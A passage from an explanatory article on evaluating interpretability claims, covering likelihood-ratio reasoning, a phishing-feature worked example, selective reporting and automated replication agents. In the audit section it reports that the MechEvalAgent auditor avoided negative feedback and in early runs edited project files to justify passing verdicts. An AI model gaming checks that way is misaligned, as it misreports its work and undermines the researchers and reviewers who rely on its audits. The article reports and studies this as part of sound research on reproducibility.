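**Agreement.** A gradient method applied to neurons, without an SAE, finds that the most influential neurons write in nearly the same direction. The result is only modest evidence because the method uses the same emails.

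**Transfer.** The analyst keeps the intervention fixed and tests it on another company's emails. The log-odds fall by 1.1.

The prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the checks make independent errors, the analyst can multiply their likelihood ratios.

| Check passed | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Null control | 4 | 0.50 |
| Repetition | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.75 |
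| Transfer | 5 | 0.94 |

At 0.94, the analyst might write: "The model relies on this direction to detect deception in emails."

A colleague then points out that nearly all the phishing emails in both companies' data contain a link to a login page, while few of the harmless ones do. A feature that detects login links would have passed every check.

Suppose one wrong claim in six has a flaw like this and passes all four checks as often as a true claim. Each check can keep the same likelihood ratio if the remaining wrong claims fail more often. But wrong claims pass all four checks at least a sixth as often as true ones, so the joint ratio is about 6 instead of 60. The odds become 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 0.60.

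The verdict should now read: "Removing this direction makes the model less likely to call emails with login links suspicious. We don't know whether the direction represents deception or the links." The first sentence reports a measured effect, so the colleague's objection doesn't affect it.

More checks of the same kind would hardly help, because a link detector would pass those too. The analyst needs to test phishing emails without links and harmless emails with them. If a true claim passes this test 80% of the time and a link detector passes it 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.60 to 0.92, and a failure lowers it to 0.25. Because it targets the most likely mistake, this test is more informative here than any of the original four.

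### The same checks in three fields

Biologists and economists use similar checks, and the checks can fail for similar reasons.

| AI models | Phylogenetics | Econometrics | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity and unexplained error | Tests of model adequacy | *R*² and overlap between groups | A wrong explanation can fit well |
| Null control | Genes that can't support either side | Placebo outcomes and earlier trends | The control may lack the bias that affects the real result |
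| Repetition | Bootstrap support | Specification curves | A constant bias repeats |
| Agreement between methods | Parsimony and likelihood, or sequences and chromosomes | Sargan–Hansen and Hausman tests | The methods may share a false assumption |
| Transfer of interventions | New species or a new outgroup | The same estimate in another group or period | The new setting may contain the same confounder |
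| Planted mechanisms | Trees grown in the laboratory | Randomised trials | The known cases may not resemble the unknown ones |

The comparison fails in one respect, because an analyst can run experiments on a model that economists and biologists can't run on their subjects. The analyst can run the same prompt with and without a feature and observe both outputs, whereas economists can't observe what a participant would have earned without a training course, and biologists can't rerun the evolutionary split between sponges and other animals. The analyst can also randomise the weights, delete a component, retrain a small model and write as many new prompts as they like.

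This freedom makes some causal questions about activations much easier to answer than those in the other two fields, so researchers have less excuse for stopping when two methods agree. But it also makes it easy to keep rerunning an analysis until it passes.

### When results have been selected to pass

The likelihood ratio of a check holds only if the analyst chose the claim first and ran the check once. Suppose true claims pass 80% of the time and wrong ones 20%, for a ratio of 4. An analyst who tries five versions and reports one that passes will find a passing version for almost every true claim, but also for 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of wrong claims, so the ratio falls to 1.5. This assumes that the five versions pass or fail independently. The ratio would fall less if they were closely related.

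Researchers can choose among many ways to search for a circuit. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested 15,840 combinations of settings for finding the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify who received an object. Every setting came from a published implementation. Mahale then converted each circuit into a standard statement of its size and location in the model, of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act.

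Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late layers. An analyst who tried five random combinations that produced a circuit would get at least one circuit of each kind about 90% of the time, and could then report either result.

Fixing the random seed, which here selected the prompts, reduced the 73.2% disagreement rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Fixing the evaluation metric reduced it by 13.8 points. An analyst who varied only the seed would probably have missed most of the disagreement. Some of the disagreement concerned only circuit size, but when Mahale ignored size in the statements and compared circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. The study covers one model and one task, and it gives every combination equal weight, although some are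 probably better than others.

Mahale also proposes a stopping rule, under which a company should file a statement only if at least 80%, 90% or 95% of the combinations produce it, depending on how much disagreement the regulator will tolerate. In the paper, 41.1% of the combinations produced the most common statement.

Training or filtering can also select for passing a check. Archetypal SAEs looked stable because every run began with the same decoder, and consensus training made attribution methods agree without ensuring they were right. In economics, keeping only studies that pass a test for pre-existing trends can increase the bias in the rest. Steenwyk and King's retracted study of sponges kept only genes on which two scores agreed, but both scores were faulty.

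Selective reporting is harder to notice when experiments cost little to run. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether an irrelevant number shifts language models' estimates, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices. Depending on the combination, the estimates moved strongly towards the number, stayed the same or moved away from it. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check. Vaccaro recommends publishing hypotheses and analysis plans in advance, along with how many prompts and models the researcher tried while developing the experiment.

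Some interpretability researchers already do this. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of SAE features, the researchers fixed their threshold and decision rule before seeing the data, then reported a result opposite to their prediction. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) lists which of its analyses the researchers planned and which they added later.

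Setting thresholds in advance prevents an analyst from changing them to suit the results, but the plan can still be poor. Mahale planned to compare the real circuits with random ones of matching sizes. The random ones appeared more stable, with 67.7% of pairs disagreeing, but only because large random circuits touch every component and so always produce the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, 27.5% of pairs of real circuits disagreed, compared with 42.3% of random pairs. The best solution is to report both comparisons and label the second as unplanned.

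A held-out check provides more protection. Suppose the analyst of the phishing feature had adjusted the analysis until it passed the first three checks, but had never looked at the other company's emails. In the worst case, only the transfer test would count as evidence. Even with no shared error, the odds would then be 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 and the probability 0.56, instead of 0.94. Once the analyst uses those emails to improve the analysis, the analyst needs a new held-out set.

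Reporting every run, including failures, lets readers judge how much selection took place. In Mahale's study, 52% of the combinations produced no circuit under the planned rule. The failure rate was 0.3% with one metric and 78% with another, so the first metric accounts for about half the surviving circuits instead of a quarter.

### Auditing research by rerunning it

Reviewers rarely have time to rerun a study. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent called MechEvalAgent to do this for interpretability research. It checks whether a study's plan, code and report match. A separate agent then tries to reproduce the results without seeing the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. MechEvalAgent also tests whether the findings hold for at least one new input and one new model.

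The researchers tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. AI agents had produced 20 of them, half by replicating known results and half by exploring open questions, and the other 10 were published human work. MechEvalAgent evaluated each project three times with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and the researchers counted an item as failed if it failed in any run. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a coherence failure, such as a conclusion that didn't match the results.

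Some of these failures would have stopped an audit early. One project's report claimed strong evidence for a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2% of the baseline. In another project, disabling the proposed circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as disabling random components, so the circuit failed a null control that the project's own researchers had run. A third project reported a correlation of 0.66, while the replication found 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't disclose.

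Human experts used the same checklist and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of items overall, whereas versions that couldn't run code agreed on about 45%. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for AI-generated projects and about an hour for human ones.

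The agreement is less impressive than it sounds because most items passed. Two evaluators who each passed three quarters of items at random would agree 0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 63% of the time. The human experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one reviewed each project. Bai and colleagues report that the agent tended to avoid giving negative feedback, and that in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass. They later restricted its access to the files.

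Bai and colleagues' replication test uses the same AI model in a new session. For the AI-generated projects, this mainly tests whether the instructions are complete, since the model may repeat its own mistakes. The test on a new model is also easy to pass, because one successful example is enough. Bai and colleagues accept that passing doesn't guarantee quality. Within the six steps, MechEvalAgent is most useful for finding faults that should stop an audit before anyone interprets the results.

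A failed automated replication is weaker evidence than a successful one. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning papers, the best agent reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained weights. It reproduced 27% without the weights and 12% without the code, where another agent reproduced 15%. Even the best agent failed on most papers when everything was available, so a failure may reflect the agent's limits as much as the paper's faults.

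Agents built for interpretability may do better. In *Mechanist* (2026), one such agent reproduced 16 recent interpretability papers and scored about 9–13% higher for reliability than Claude Code, a general coding agent.

One automated replication may not be enough. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes 12 runs on four papers, in which repeated attempts at the same paper differed in the claims tested and the rules for accepting evidence. An auditor should therefore choose the claims and set the rules before starting the agent, as in a manual audit.

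### What to report

Several groups have proposed reporting standards for interpretability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers to state what must be true for a causal estimate to be right, as economists do. Researchers would say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy behind it and list its assumptions. They would also test each main assumption or describe what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion changes if the assumption fails. For activation patching, one assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway.

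Lin and Liu found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of ten papers, or in a larger set of 30. The result for the set of 30 is weak evidence, because the coders read only the abstracts and basic details of those papers and would not have seen a section in the main text.

Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a method with simple baselines, such as random directions and single neurons, and reporting its failures and its results on every dimension of their framework. Lan and colleagues add that the interventions, thresholds, datasets and code should be in a structured format that lets an auditor recompute the statistics. The auditor also needs the seeds and logs of each run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that 83% of the systems release their code but only 38% release seeds and execution traces.

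The wording of the verdict should depend on which tests pass. *Internal Validity*, part of an online guide to evaluating mechanistic claims, calls a component necessary if removing it reduces the behaviour by more than 10% and removing a random component of equal size reduces it by less than 5%. A circuit is sufficient if it alone reproduces at least 70% of the behaviour on held-out prompts. A component that passes only the first test is "causally implicated, not localized", and one that passes only the second is "a capable route, not shown necessary".

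These cut-offs are conventions, and Barez and colleagues concede that such thresholds may lack theoretical grounding. The result can also depend on the kind of ablation. *Internal Validity* cites a GPT-2 circuit whose faithfulness was 87% when the researchers replaced other components with their average activations, but below 50% with some other kinds of ablation. The circuit would pass the 70% threshold in the first case and fail it in the second, so the guide recommends testing at least two kinds of ablation and reporting the range.

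The same guide's *Case Study* of SAE features rates most of them "proposed", its lowest verdict, which means that someone has found and labelled them but has little evidence that the model uses them. One reason is that analysts often support a label with the same texts they used to write it, those that activate the feature most. The strongest features, which reappear across seeds and change the output when steered, come close to the next level, "causally suggestive".

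Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. In the phishing audit, a complete list of passes would not have shown whether the feature detected deception or login links. The report should therefore name the most likely remaining mistake and the test that would expose it.
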